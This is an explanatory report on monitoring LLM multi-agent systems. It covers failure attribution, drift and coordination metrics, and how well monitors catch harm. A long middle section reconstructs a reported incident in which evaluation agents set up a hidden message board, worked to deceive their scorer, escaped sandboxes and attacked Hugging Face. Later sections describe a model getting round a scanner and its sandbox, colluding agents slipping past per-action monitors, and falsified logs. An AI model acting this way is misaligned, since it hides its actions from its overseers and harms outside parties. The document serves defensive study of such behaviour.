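Agreement between agents is less reassuring if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three agents each judge whether a case is eligible, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or one in 1,000. Overseers can test the agents on 1,000 old cases with known answers. If all three are wrong in 60 of those, their mistakes coincide 60 times as often as they would if they were independent.

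Shared mistakes don't prove that the agents misled each other, since some cases are hard enough that all three would get them wrong working alone. The shop can check by recording each agent's answer before and after they exchange messages. If all three were wrong in 20 cases before the exchange and 60 after it, the exchange added 40 shared mistakes.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three forecasting cases in which agents worked badly together. In one, agents that criticised each other's answers gave up a correct minority view. In another, the later agents in a chain gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found real evidence. In the third, the agents settled near the midpoint of their estimates. Three cases are too few to establish how common these patterns are.

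For live cases, where nobody knows the right answer yet, the shop can count the separate sources behind an agreement. If all three workers treat the double refund as eligible, but the second and third rely on the first worker's summary, the agreement rests on a single reading of the customer's letter. Sometimes one source is enough, such as when three agents take a delivery date from the order database.

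### Testing whether a group is coordinated

A company may also want to know whether its agents work as a group at all, or only side by side. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tests this with information theory, which measures how much one quantity helps to predict another. The unit is the bit, the information in one toss of a fair coin. One of the tests compares the group as a whole with its members taken separately:

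S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + I(X₂ now; V next) + …]

Here V describes the state of the group, each X is one agent's behaviour, and I is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity provides about another. If S is positive, the group's present state predicts its future better than the agents' separate behaviour can explain.

Imagine two workers that each choose between a refund queue and a complaints queue every minute. V records whether they are in the same queue or different ones. Over 1,000 minutes, the shop counts these transitions:

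| | Same queue next minute | Different queues next minute |
|---|---|---|
| **Same queue now** | 450 | 50 |
| **Different queues now** | 50 | 450 |

The arrangement persists 90% of the time, and the mutual information is 2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05/0.25), or about 0.53 bits. If each worker spends half its time in each queue, and one worker's queue doesn't help predict whether the pair will be together in the next minute, then each worker alone provides 0 bits, and S = 0.53 − 0 − 0 = 0.53. Something that isn't visible in either worker's choices alone keeps the arrangement going.

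A rota that assigned the workers to queues would produce the same counts, even if neither worker took any notice of the other. Small samples also produce false positives. With ten possible values for each quantity and only 100 observations, two unrelated series show about 0.7 bits of mutual information on average. The shop should therefore shuffle the order of the observations many times, recompute S each time, and count how often the shuffled data give a value as high as the real one.

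A negative S does not rule out a close link between agents, so the test would miss agents that copy each other's mistakes. If the two workers always move together and V records which queue they are in, again with 90% persistence, each worker alone predicts V as well as the pair does, and S = 0.53 − 1.06 = −0.53.

Riedl applied these ideas to a guessing game in which groups of agents couldn't talk to each other and received minimal feedback about the group's result. Groups with no special instructions showed strong links over time but little alignment towards the goal. When Riedl gave each agent a persona and told it to think about what the others might do, their guesses began to complement each other. Agents can therefore score high on links over time and still work badly together, so a company would need to compare the score with the quality of the results. No one yet knows whether the measure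 works on a system with tools, messages and real customers.

### Behaviour that changes over long runs

In January, the second worker finds 60% of cases eligible and 30% ineligible, and returns 10% with a question. By April the shares are 75%, 22% and 3%. That is a change of 15 percentage points, calculated as half the sum of the differences, (15 + 8 + 7) / 2. The worker's own labels are a better measure of this change than the reviewers' approvals, because approvals can also change when the reviewers do.

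A faulty batch of kettles could produce the same figures, because more customers would then have a good claim. To find out, the shop can give the April version of the worker 200 cases from January. If it now finds 75% of them eligible, the worker has changed, perhaps because the model's provider updated it. If it still finds about 60% eligible, the customers' requests have changed. Running the January cases twice would show how much the answers vary from run to run.

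Behaviour can also change within one run. Many agents keep only the most recent part of a long conversation, and Wang, Pei and colleagues note that this can discard an important early instruction. The shop could check for this by plotting rule violations against the step number. But difficult cases take more steps, so late steps would show more violations even if the agent had lost no instructions. Comparing early and late steps within the same long cases removes much of this effect.

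*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an Agent Stability Index that combines twelve measurements, including the consistency of an agent's answers, its use of tools and its agreement with other agents. The supporting results come from simulation and theoretical modelling, so they can show how the index would respond if agents drifted in the assumed way, but not how often deployed agents drift. A single index can also hide a serious change. If the share of complete handoffs were one of twelve equally weighted measurements and fell from 95% to 35% while the others stayed the same, the index would drop by only 5 points.

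*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested actual models, though in an artificial setting. Each agent received a goal and then faced pressure to pursue competing ones. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. The models are now old, so the experiment is better evidence that drift can happen than of how much to expect today.

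### Naming the agent and step at fault

Once the shop knows that it paid twice, it will want to know which agent went wrong and when. Researchers call this failure attribution. The standard test is Who&When (Zhang et al., 2025), a set of 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that 126 of the runs are fairly short and come from automatically generated systems, while the other 58 are longer and come from a hand-built system. The original methods identified the exact step in 25.5% of the first group and 8.8% of the second.

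Newer models have improved on this without any special method. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) gave the model Opus 5 the plain log, and it named the right step in 46.4% of the automated runs. They then had it build a graph of the run before choosing a step. Each point in the graph covers one or more steps, and an arrow means a later step reused something from an earlier one in a way connected to the failure. The model starts from a suspicious point and follows the arrows backwards. It may move the blame to an earlier step only if the log confirms that the later step shows the error described on the arrow between them.

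In the refund case, the visible symptom is the payment for two items. The payment followed from the second worker's eligibility decision, which relied on the first worker's summary. The customer's letter mentions the bank's refund, but the summary leaves it out. The log shows that the decision and the payment both repeat this omission, so the error began with the first worker.

The graph raised step accuracy to 55.2% on the automated runs and from 22.4% to 29.3% on the hand-built ones. On the automated runs, it identified the right agent 71.2% of the time and came within three steps of the right step 84% of the time. In August 2026, Bakish and colleagues reported the 55.2% as a record for the automated set, up from 51.6%. But both sets are small. The graph added 11 correct answers across 125 automated runs and 4 across 58 hand-built ones, and it beat the earlier record by fewer than five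 runs.

FAMAS, a much simpler method that attributes failures without a language model, does better on the hand-built runs. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* lists it at 41.4% there, but only 23.8% on the automated runs. FAMAS compares repeated runs of the same task to find actions that are more common in the failed ones. If the shop ran the damaged-items case twenty times and the summary omitted the bank in nine of ten failures but only one of ten successes, the summary would be the most likely cause. Repeating a task is practical in a test environment but not with real payments.

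In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for the first failure from which a run never recovers. Their software writes checks based on the tool definitions, any company rules, and the run so far. In one example, an agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available, and a check counts the options in the tool's output. A language model then reads the run together with the list of failed checks. They tested the method on 170 failed runs that people had labelled, taking 20 to 24 minutes per run.

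| Test set | Median steps per run | Model alone | With AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in cloud services | 3 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Runs from earlier benchmarks | 10 | 51.9% | 61.5% |
| Web and file tasks | 33 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
| Retail customer service, one agent | 36 | 29.9% | 42.7% |

The percentages show how often each method named the exact step. Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over earlier work, but the gain over the same model without the checks is only 2 to 13 percentage points. Even that gain is slightly overstated, because the last column uses the best of several AgentRx settings for each set. Run length seems to affect accuracy more than the method does. When there were only three steps to choose from, the model usually named the right one without the checks.

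The checks can also point to a consequence instead of a cause. In one run, the coordinator treated a PDF as downloaded when it wasn't and planned around it. Much later, a safety filter blocked a request, and AgentRx identified the filter as the cause.

One difficulty is that a failed run may not have one decisive step. Barke and colleagues found 295 failures in 44 runs of web and file tasks. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that many of a newer model's "wrong" answers were later steps in the same chain of events as the step labelled as decisive. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) adds that the position of the labelled step can inflate scores. If the second step were labelled in 30% of runs, always choosing step two would score 30% without any analysis of the runs. Scores should therefore be compared with such a rule.

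Who&When Pro, a newer and larger benchmark, avoids some of this by planting the errors. Its makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, which gave them 12,326 cases with a known cause (*ReCast*, 2026). Planting an error can leave traces that reveal its location, which *BLADE* (2026) removes, and *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs still have several acceptable answers. Single-agent scores are already close to the ceiling, according to *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), so the multi-agent cases are now more useful.

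Attribution can't warn the shop that something is going wrong. Wang, Sun and colleagues compare 16 studies of failure diagnosis, all of which analyse finished runs already known to have failed. Nobody would have used these methods on the double payment until someone noticed the missing money. *MASIF* (2026) studies errors that didn't decide the outcome, in successful runs as well as failed ones. For the shop, one example would be a summary that omitted an earlier refund in a case the second worker happened to reject for another reason.

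### How strong the evidence is for each signal

The ranking below puts signals tested on labelled runs first. "Only proposed" means that the signal can be calculated, but none of the studies above tested it on working agents.

| Rank | Signal | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent and step at fault | Several methods tested on labelled failures; the best exact-step scores are about 55% on short runs and 41% on long ones | Tested, but only after a known failure |
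| 2 | Repeated work and loops | The most common failure in Cemri and colleagues' data; working detectors exist | Partly tested |
| 3 | Missing or garbled information in handoffs | People labelled it consistently in the 824 logs of *AgentAsk* | Failure well documented; score for dropped content only proposed |
| 4 | Ignored replies | Rare in Cemri and colleagues' data, more common in some consultations in *Ask Your Advisor* | Failure documented; rerun test only proposed |
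| 5 | Drift within a long run | Experiments with older models in an artificial setting | Partly tested |
| 6 | Coordination beyond separate behaviour | Riedl's guessing game | Tested in a game only |
| 7 | Shared mistakes | Three forecasting cases | Before-and-after comparison only proposed |
| 8 | New links and sudden hubs | Tracing tools record the necessary fields | Only proposed |
| 9 | Combined drift index | Rath's simulations | Only proposed |

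## What happens when agents communicate outside the recorded channels?

All the signals above depend on agents communicating through recorded channels. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, a week after it ended.

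Most of the evidence comes from two documents dated 26 August 2026. OpenAI's technical report includes a timeline of what the company noticed and when. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what the agents did. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked on this case with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### A message board inside a package store

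The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It contained the agents in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments without direct internet access. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal package store, Artifactory. Many runs shared the same store and login.

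Some of the tasks were probably impossible. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of them had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The main board began when an agent with an impossible task noticed other agents' activity in the store and left a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

METR found that most of the work on the board was soon about deceiving the program that scored the test. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents expected to find clues about how the scoring worked. While it was active, one agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. Anyone who had known which messages to count could have identified that agent as a hub from a message graph.

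METR also searched for agents that tried to warn a person. It found three to six that briefly considered doing so in their reasoning, and none that did.

OpenAI had stored transcripts of the agents' trajectories, which include most of the commands that wrote to the board. But each command was a request to the package store, which the agents had permission to use, and nothing linked the writer of a message to its readers. The agents' reasoning was often explicit (one wrote "We've found other agents!"), so a person who opened the right transcript would have quickly understood what was happening.

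### Ten weeks of warning signs

The table shows what people could have seen before OpenAI understood what had happened.

| Date (2026) | What was visible | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | The first message on a board, asking for a missing file | Other agents, and no person that OpenAI mentions |
| About 26 May | An agent using the board, and forbidden internet access | An internal team |
| 27 June | A scan of the research network, then the board itself | On-call responders |
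| 5 July | A crash of the package store, and an unauthorised administrator | Incident responders |
| 16 July | Hugging Face's announcement of a break-in | The public |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity around the package store | Incident responders |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved | Responders at both companies |

The message of 12 May came from an agent in a training run. According to OpenAI, an agent had already written the first stray file to the store on 20 April. At the time, the company monitored agents' reasoning mostly in its internal coding work and not in research runs. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters report, based on four unnamed sources, that OpenAI did not monitor evaluation runs by default and that staff sometimes struggled with the volume of data.

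In late May, a team noticed the board and the internet access. OpenAI doesn't identify the team or explain whom it told. According to Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, the company disallowed the access, but agents kept finding ways onto the internet through May and June. Staff may have become used to such episodes. An unnamed employee told TIME, as quoted by The Decoder, that models had broken out of sandboxes before and that staff always tried to patch them. A team that sees an escape only as a gap to patch has little reason to tell incident responders that agents in separate runs are exchanging messages.

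The alert of 27 June was the clearest missed opportunity. A security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which ones respond. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package store as a message board and a route to other systems. They had the essential facts two weeks before the attack, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

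OpenAI gives no reason for that advice. Since ExploitGym tests hacking, the sweep may have looked like agents doing their assigned work. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises the company's report for including essentially no reasoning from its employees. Without that reasoning, outsiders cannot tell whether the staff misjudged the risk, lacked the authority to stop the run, or thought another team was handling it.

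A week later, the agents put so much traffic through the package store that it stopped working. Responders found an unauthorised administrator account and other changes. They quickly took the store offline, revoked the agents' logins, rebuilt the store with tighter restrictions and reported the flaw to its maker. But OpenAI writes that the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board or its significance, although on-call responders had identified it eight days earlier.

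The repair addressed the software flaw but not the agents' cooperation. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents had started a new board by the next day. Rebuilding the store had erased the old messages but couldn't change what the models had learned. The research model behind most of the attack had trained while the earlier board existed, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply during one of its training runs.

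OpenAI's timeline lists no alert during the attack, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the incident affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security tool flagged the unusual account activity. Responders began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours later, but they still saw no link to Hugging Face.

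Responders discovered the link the next day, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation and had found the address of OpenAI's package store in its records. Each company held only part of the evidence, so they had to compare their records to see the connection.

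Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. Better monitoring might have caught the message of 12 May. The monitoring worked on 27 June, but the failure was in the decision that followed.

Senior executives may also have had a more general warning. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) quotes a New York Times report about two unnamed employees who had emailed executives months earlier to say that OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during tests. The employees said that executives told them the tests had to move quickly to release the models on time, and that no new security measures followed.

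### Reconstructing the sequence of events

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had two main sources. The first was a copy of the part of the package store that held the main board. It contained 1.2 million entries with the prefix that agents used for their messages. Most were fragments of about 6,000 files that agents had split into roughly a million pieces, but about 63,000 were ordinary messages. The second was about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought, many of them millions of tokens long.

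The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but, unlike the spans in the refund trace, no times for single actions. METR therefore had to estimate the order. It looked for steps at which an agent had seen the real time, for instance in the reply from a web server, and spaced the steps in between evenly:

time of step k = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (k − k₁) / (k₂ − k₁)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the known times at steps k₁ and k₂. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:10 at step 120, the formula gives 14:05 as the time of step 110.

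To test the method, METR hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the estimates are in long stretches without any. Errors of a few minutes hardly matter when tracing the course of a four-day incident, but they could place an answer before its question.

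Three people could not read this much text in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI analysts, agents built on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. This used about $400,000 in API credits (prepaid use of the model), or roughly $300 per transcript, which OpenAI provided free. The analysts searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as joining the attack or deceiving people, and wrote well over a thousand pages.

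The analysts also made mistakes that METR did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Some errors were matters of judgement. An agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description, but the AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive.

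METR's AI analysts, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, so METR could not rule out that the analysts would protect those agents. It found no case of an analyst lying but was not confident that it would have noticed one. People checked selected passages themselves, though many were hard to understand without reading far more of the transcript.

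### Estimating how much is missing

METR also needed to know how much of the agents' activity its transcripts covered. Nobody can work this out from the transcripts alone, because the missing runs are not among them. The message board provided a separate list of events to compare them with. METR drew messages at random from the board and had an AI analyst search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one:

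coverage ≈ messages traced to an author / messages sampled

METR and OpenAI made this comparison several times as the set of transcripts grew.

| Transcripts searched | Messages sampled | Share traced |
|---|---|---|
| About 285, chosen for signs of the attack | 15 about the attack | 20%, or 40% after a closer search by OpenAI |
| The same 285, in a larger check by OpenAI | About 300 about the attack | 25% |
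| About 1,300, including all runs found by searching for the board | 100 of any kind except files | 93% to the exact action, 99% to an agent |

OpenAI picked the 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, but they contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. A simple search for runs that mentioned the board produced the larger set. METR had already written two versions of its report before this came to light, both with warnings about missing data.

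In that larger set, the AI analyst found the exact action behind 93 of the 100 messages. It matched six more to an agent without finding the action, mostly because the transcript ended too early or was missing content. It could not trace the remaining message at all.

METR concludes that its transcripts include the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but only a little over 90% of the activity itself. The estimate for activity is based on finding 93 of 100 sampled items, which is compatible with a true share of about 86% to 97%. The estimate for agents is based on finding 99, which is compatible with a share as low as about 95%, so the sample alone doesn't quite support "well over 95%."

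Tracing also covers only the channel that supplied the sample. The agents also exchanged messages elsewhere in the package store and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages inside the store. METR found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully. If the agents had used another board that nobody discovered, its messages could not have been in the sample, and the estimate would have been just as high.

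The refund shop can use the same method before anything goes wrong. It could pick 100 payments at random from its bank statement and look for each one's matching span in its own record. If it finds 93, its record covers about 93% of payments. The bank statement is a useful check because it doesn't depend on the shop's recording software. For shared case notes, the shop could check its record against the storage server's own log of reads and writes.

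### Limits of the investigation

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the warning signs in May, the events of 19 July or the quality of the company's response. The detection timeline therefore relies on OpenAI's own account. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

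OpenAI also supplied the data and could remove non-public information from METR's text. METR states that none of the removals were important to its conclusions, except those it marks. It took no payment, but it acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some decisions about wording and removals.

Agents may have altered some of the records. They had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. As far as METR could find, these were all in small tests, and OpenAI writes that no such attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The copy of the board dates from 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the store. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the messages but cannot rule it out.

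METR also does not know why the attack faded when it did. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs. If so, the attack might have gone further without this interruption, which had no known connection to any alert.

### What could have exposed the board sooner

Counting what the package store contained might have been enough. Besides the messages, the part of the store that METR examined held about 18.8 million entries, fewer than 5% of which looked like ordinary use on a first inspection. A daily count of entries that matched no known software package would have risen steeply, and people could have noticed the rise without reading any messages. The count could also rise because developers had added a new kind of package, but opening a few entries would show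 whether that was the reason.

The shop could do the same with its case notes by counting the notes on each case and listing agents that read notes on cases they aren't working on. It should also give each agent its own login. When many agents share a login, as they did at OpenAI, the login alone can't show which agent wrote an entry or which agents read it.

The record also needs protection from the agents it describes. On 19 July, agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's internal systems, including some for its security-monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that they used these to interfere with monitoring, but a company should not rely on agents leaving its monitoring alone. It is safer for the payment service, rather than the agent's own machine, to record each payment in a log on a separate system. That system should accept new entries but no changes to existing ones, and no agent should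 have a login for it. The shop can then compare the log with the agents' transcripts and investigate any payment that appears in only one of them.

None of this helps if the people who receive the evidence do not share it. By 5 July, three groups at OpenAI had dealt with the same package store: one team saw the board in May, on-call staff found it again in June, and responders repaired the store. A shared incident list, searchable by affected system, would have let the July responders find the earlier observations in minutes.

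OpenAI says it is now defining which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who may stop a run. It has also extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning, which it says would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Under a new rule, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. The rule would have required them to pause the evaluation on 27 June, when they let it continue even though they had confirmed what the agents were doing. It will also stop some harmless runs, and how many depends on how often the monitors raise false alarms.

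## How well do automated monitors read the record?

The monitor that reads the record first largely determines how many harmless runs a company stops and how many harmful ones it misses. Today that monitor is usually a language model with written instructions. It can do well when its input includes the decisive evidence. But harm is rare in ordinary work, so even a good monitor's alerts are mostly false. Most monitors also judge one action or one agent at a time, so they can miss harm that comes from what several agents do together.

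### What a monitor reads and returns

*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a monitor as a model paired with a prompt. The model receives a trajectory containing the user's requests, the agent's tool calls and the tools' outputs. It writes out its reasoning, then gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10. A company that uses such a monitor must choose the score that triggers an alert to a person.

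In the refund system, the monitor might be given the third worker's trajectory and the refund policy, and asked whether the latest payment would harm the shop or a customer. It would probably answer no for the double payment, because that trajectory doesn't include the remark about the bank. A stronger model would give the same answer from the same input.

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) describes a monitor that works in two stages. Simple rules first pick out risky actions, such as sending something out after reading sensitive data. A language model then examines each selected action before the agent carries it out. The model receives the task description, the agent's recent records and the reason the rule fired. Messages from other agents are kept in full, but long tool outputs are shortened. The model returns a verdict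 of benign, suspicious or malicious and cites the records that support it. After one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones, the software flags the agent, blocks the action and shuts the agent down.

The way the software counts verdicts strongly affects the results. When the model examined every action in a set of workplace tasks, it caught 81.5% of harmful runs and wrongly flagged 11.8% of harmless ones. Without the rule about three suspicious verdicts, the same answers would have caught 61.7% of harmful runs and wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless ones.

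When rules first selected which actions to check, the model examined 2.33 actions per run instead of 8.15, and detection fell to 72.8%. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the ten harmful runs that only the full check had caught. In five of them, the rules had skipped the decisive action. Two of those actions were browser clicks, which the log stored as element numbers without the button text, so no rule could have identified what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the model had examined the right actions but judged them too mildly.

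### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitored 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, then OpenAI's most powerful model. It read the full conversation, including the agent's chain of thought, its tool calls and everything it had seen. More severe cases went to people for review within 30 minutes. The unmonitored 0.1% came mostly from employees' custom or local set-ups.

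The monitor found agents that tried to get around restrictions, upload files to the public internet, and plant instructions for the user to follow. In one case, an automated script asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began replying with demands to delete login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack. The case shows how much a severity score depends on a guess about the cause. OpenAI had found no real case of sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance.

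These results don't establish the monitor's detection rate. The monitor flagged everything employees had reported on their own, and problems nobody had reported, but employees report only what they notice. Planting harmful runs for the monitor to find would be a better test for OpenAI to use.

The 99.9% also refers only to coding work, so it doesn't include evaluations such as the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

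OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a broader monitoring system built after the attack. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power at each stage. These search the full sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a possible problem. The most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams, and the 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm starts then. Under these targets, an agent could continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. That may be soon enough to limit a long attack, but the shop's payment takes less than a second, so only a check that runs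 before the payment could prevent it.

### From single actions to whole trajectories

OpenAI's March monitor read whole conversations, but safeguards that can stop an agent immediately often judge one action at a time. These safeguards block forbidden actions and ask the user to approve sensitive ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, explains why judging actions one at a time was not enough for an internal model built to work alone for very long periods.

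Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, its instructions allowed it to post results only on Slack, but the public benchmark's instructions called for results on GitHub. The model spent an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox, found one, and published its result on GitHub. In another case, it tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the first attempt, and the model got past it through steps that could each look acceptable alone. The model said in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was working around the scanner, so anyone who read the whole trajectory would have known what the steps were for.

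OpenAI suspended access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the trajectory as it grows. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and that those they missed were all of low severity.

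It gives no counts, and the severity ratings are its own. One of the "low-severity" misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop if it hadn't timed out. The replays don't reproduce the original runs exactly, because the model may act differently each time. They support the case for reading whole trajectories, but they can't provide a detection rate.

A monitor can also miss information it needs when a trajectory is long. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and a monitor built on a similar model may have the same weakness. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues keep the task description in the monitor's input throughout.

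### Several agents at once

A complete trajectory still belongs to one agent, while cooperation like that on the message board at OpenAI is spread over many.

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson et al., 2026) tested monitors on groups of agents that repair software in a shared workspace. One compromised agent tried to insert a vulnerability in one condition, and two agents colluded in another. The monitor was a smaller model that judged each action before it took effect, and a second version also kept track of earlier actions.

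| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, one compromised agent | Attacks that succeeded, two colluding agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 30% |
| Monitor judging each action | 12% | 30% |
| Monitor that also keeps a history | 12% | 34% |

Hagag and colleagues say the difference arises because each colluding agent's actions can look harmless in isolation. The collusion figures are very uncertain, with ranges from about 19% to 48%, so the monitors may have had a modest effect that the test couldn't detect. The attacks followed fixed templates, which probably made the monitors look better against the single agent than they would against one that adapts. Both monitors judged one action at a time, so the test didn't measure how well a monitor would do if it judged the pair's combined work.

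Zhang and colleagues report better results from two small simulations. In one, an outside agent tries to talk a group of agents into revealing a secret key. In the other, a compromised agent asks another agent to destroy a data store, presenting the task as routine maintenance. Their monitor caught all 20 attacks and flagged none of 20 harmless runs.

These were easier cases, because each attack ended in one plainly dangerous action that the monitor could trace back through the messages. The rules picked out almost nothing from the harmless runs, which suggests that those runs contained little that resembled an attack. Zero false alarms in 20 runs is also consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 14%.

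For refunds, the shop could give the monitor the linked trace of a whole case, including the customer's letter, the summary, the eligibility decision and the payment. One case has only about ten actions, so length isn't a problem. To find agents cooperating across cases, a monitor might have to compare a thousand traces, which would be long enough to cause problems, so the counts of messages and stored files are probably a better place to start.

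### Ten harmful actions among 10,000

Suppose the shop's monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a day with 10 harmful actions and 9,990 harmless ones, it raises 9 real alerts and about 100 false ones:

precision = 9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

About one in twelve of these alerts points to a real problem. Catching all ten harmful actions would raise precision only to 9% if the monitor still flagged 1% of the harmless ones. If it kept its 90% detection rate but flagged only 0.1% of harmless actions, precision would rise to 47%.

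Test results often understate the share of alerts that are false, because test sets contain a much higher proportion of harm than ordinary work does. Zhang and colleagues used 81 harmful runs and 68 harmless ones. When the monitor examined every action, it flagged 66 of the harmful runs and 8 of the harmless ones, so 89% of its alerts were real. If the shop's ten harmful actions fall in ten of its 1,000 daily cases and the same rates apply, only about 8 of the monitor's 125 daily alerts would be real.

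| Version of the monitor | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action examined | 8.2 of 10 | 117 of 990 | 6.5% |
| Rules select the actions | 7.3 of 10 | 58 of 990 | 11% |

With the rules in front, the shop would miss roughly one more harmful case a day but have half as many false alerts to read. The rates are unlikely to carry over exactly. On another set of runs, Zhang and colleagues found that the version with rules flagged 24.2% of harmless runs instead of 5.9%, so the shop would have to measure the false-alarm rate on its own traffic.

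False alarms also add up over a long task. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and its mistakes are independent, a task of 33 harmless actions has a 28% chance of at least one false alarm. In tests by Hagag and colleagues, the monitor wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks. The agents recovered by trying again, and the share of tasks they completed didn't measurably change. Raising the threshold for blocking removed the false alarms, but it also raised the compromised agent's success rate from 12% to 30%.

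A company can have a second monitor check the alerts before a person sees them. If the second monitor keeps 90% of the shop's real alerts and dismisses 90% of the false ones, reviewers receive about 8 real alerts and 10 false ones a day, and precision rises to about 45%. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes, because if both misread the same harmless actions, reviewers still receive most of the false alerts.

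A reviewer who receives an alert that doesn't locate the misbehaviour still has to find the step at fault, which the attribution methods did in only about half of short runs. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test of monitor reliability, measures whether monitors detect misbehaviour but not whether they can locate it in a long trajectory.

### What the chain of thought adds

An agent's actions may look the same whether it made an honest mistake or meant to cheat, but its chain of thought sometimes shows which. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a monitor for a model that was learning to write code and often cheated by making the tests pass without solving the task. The monitor caught far more of this cheating when it could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, because the model often wrote plainly that it was going to cheat.

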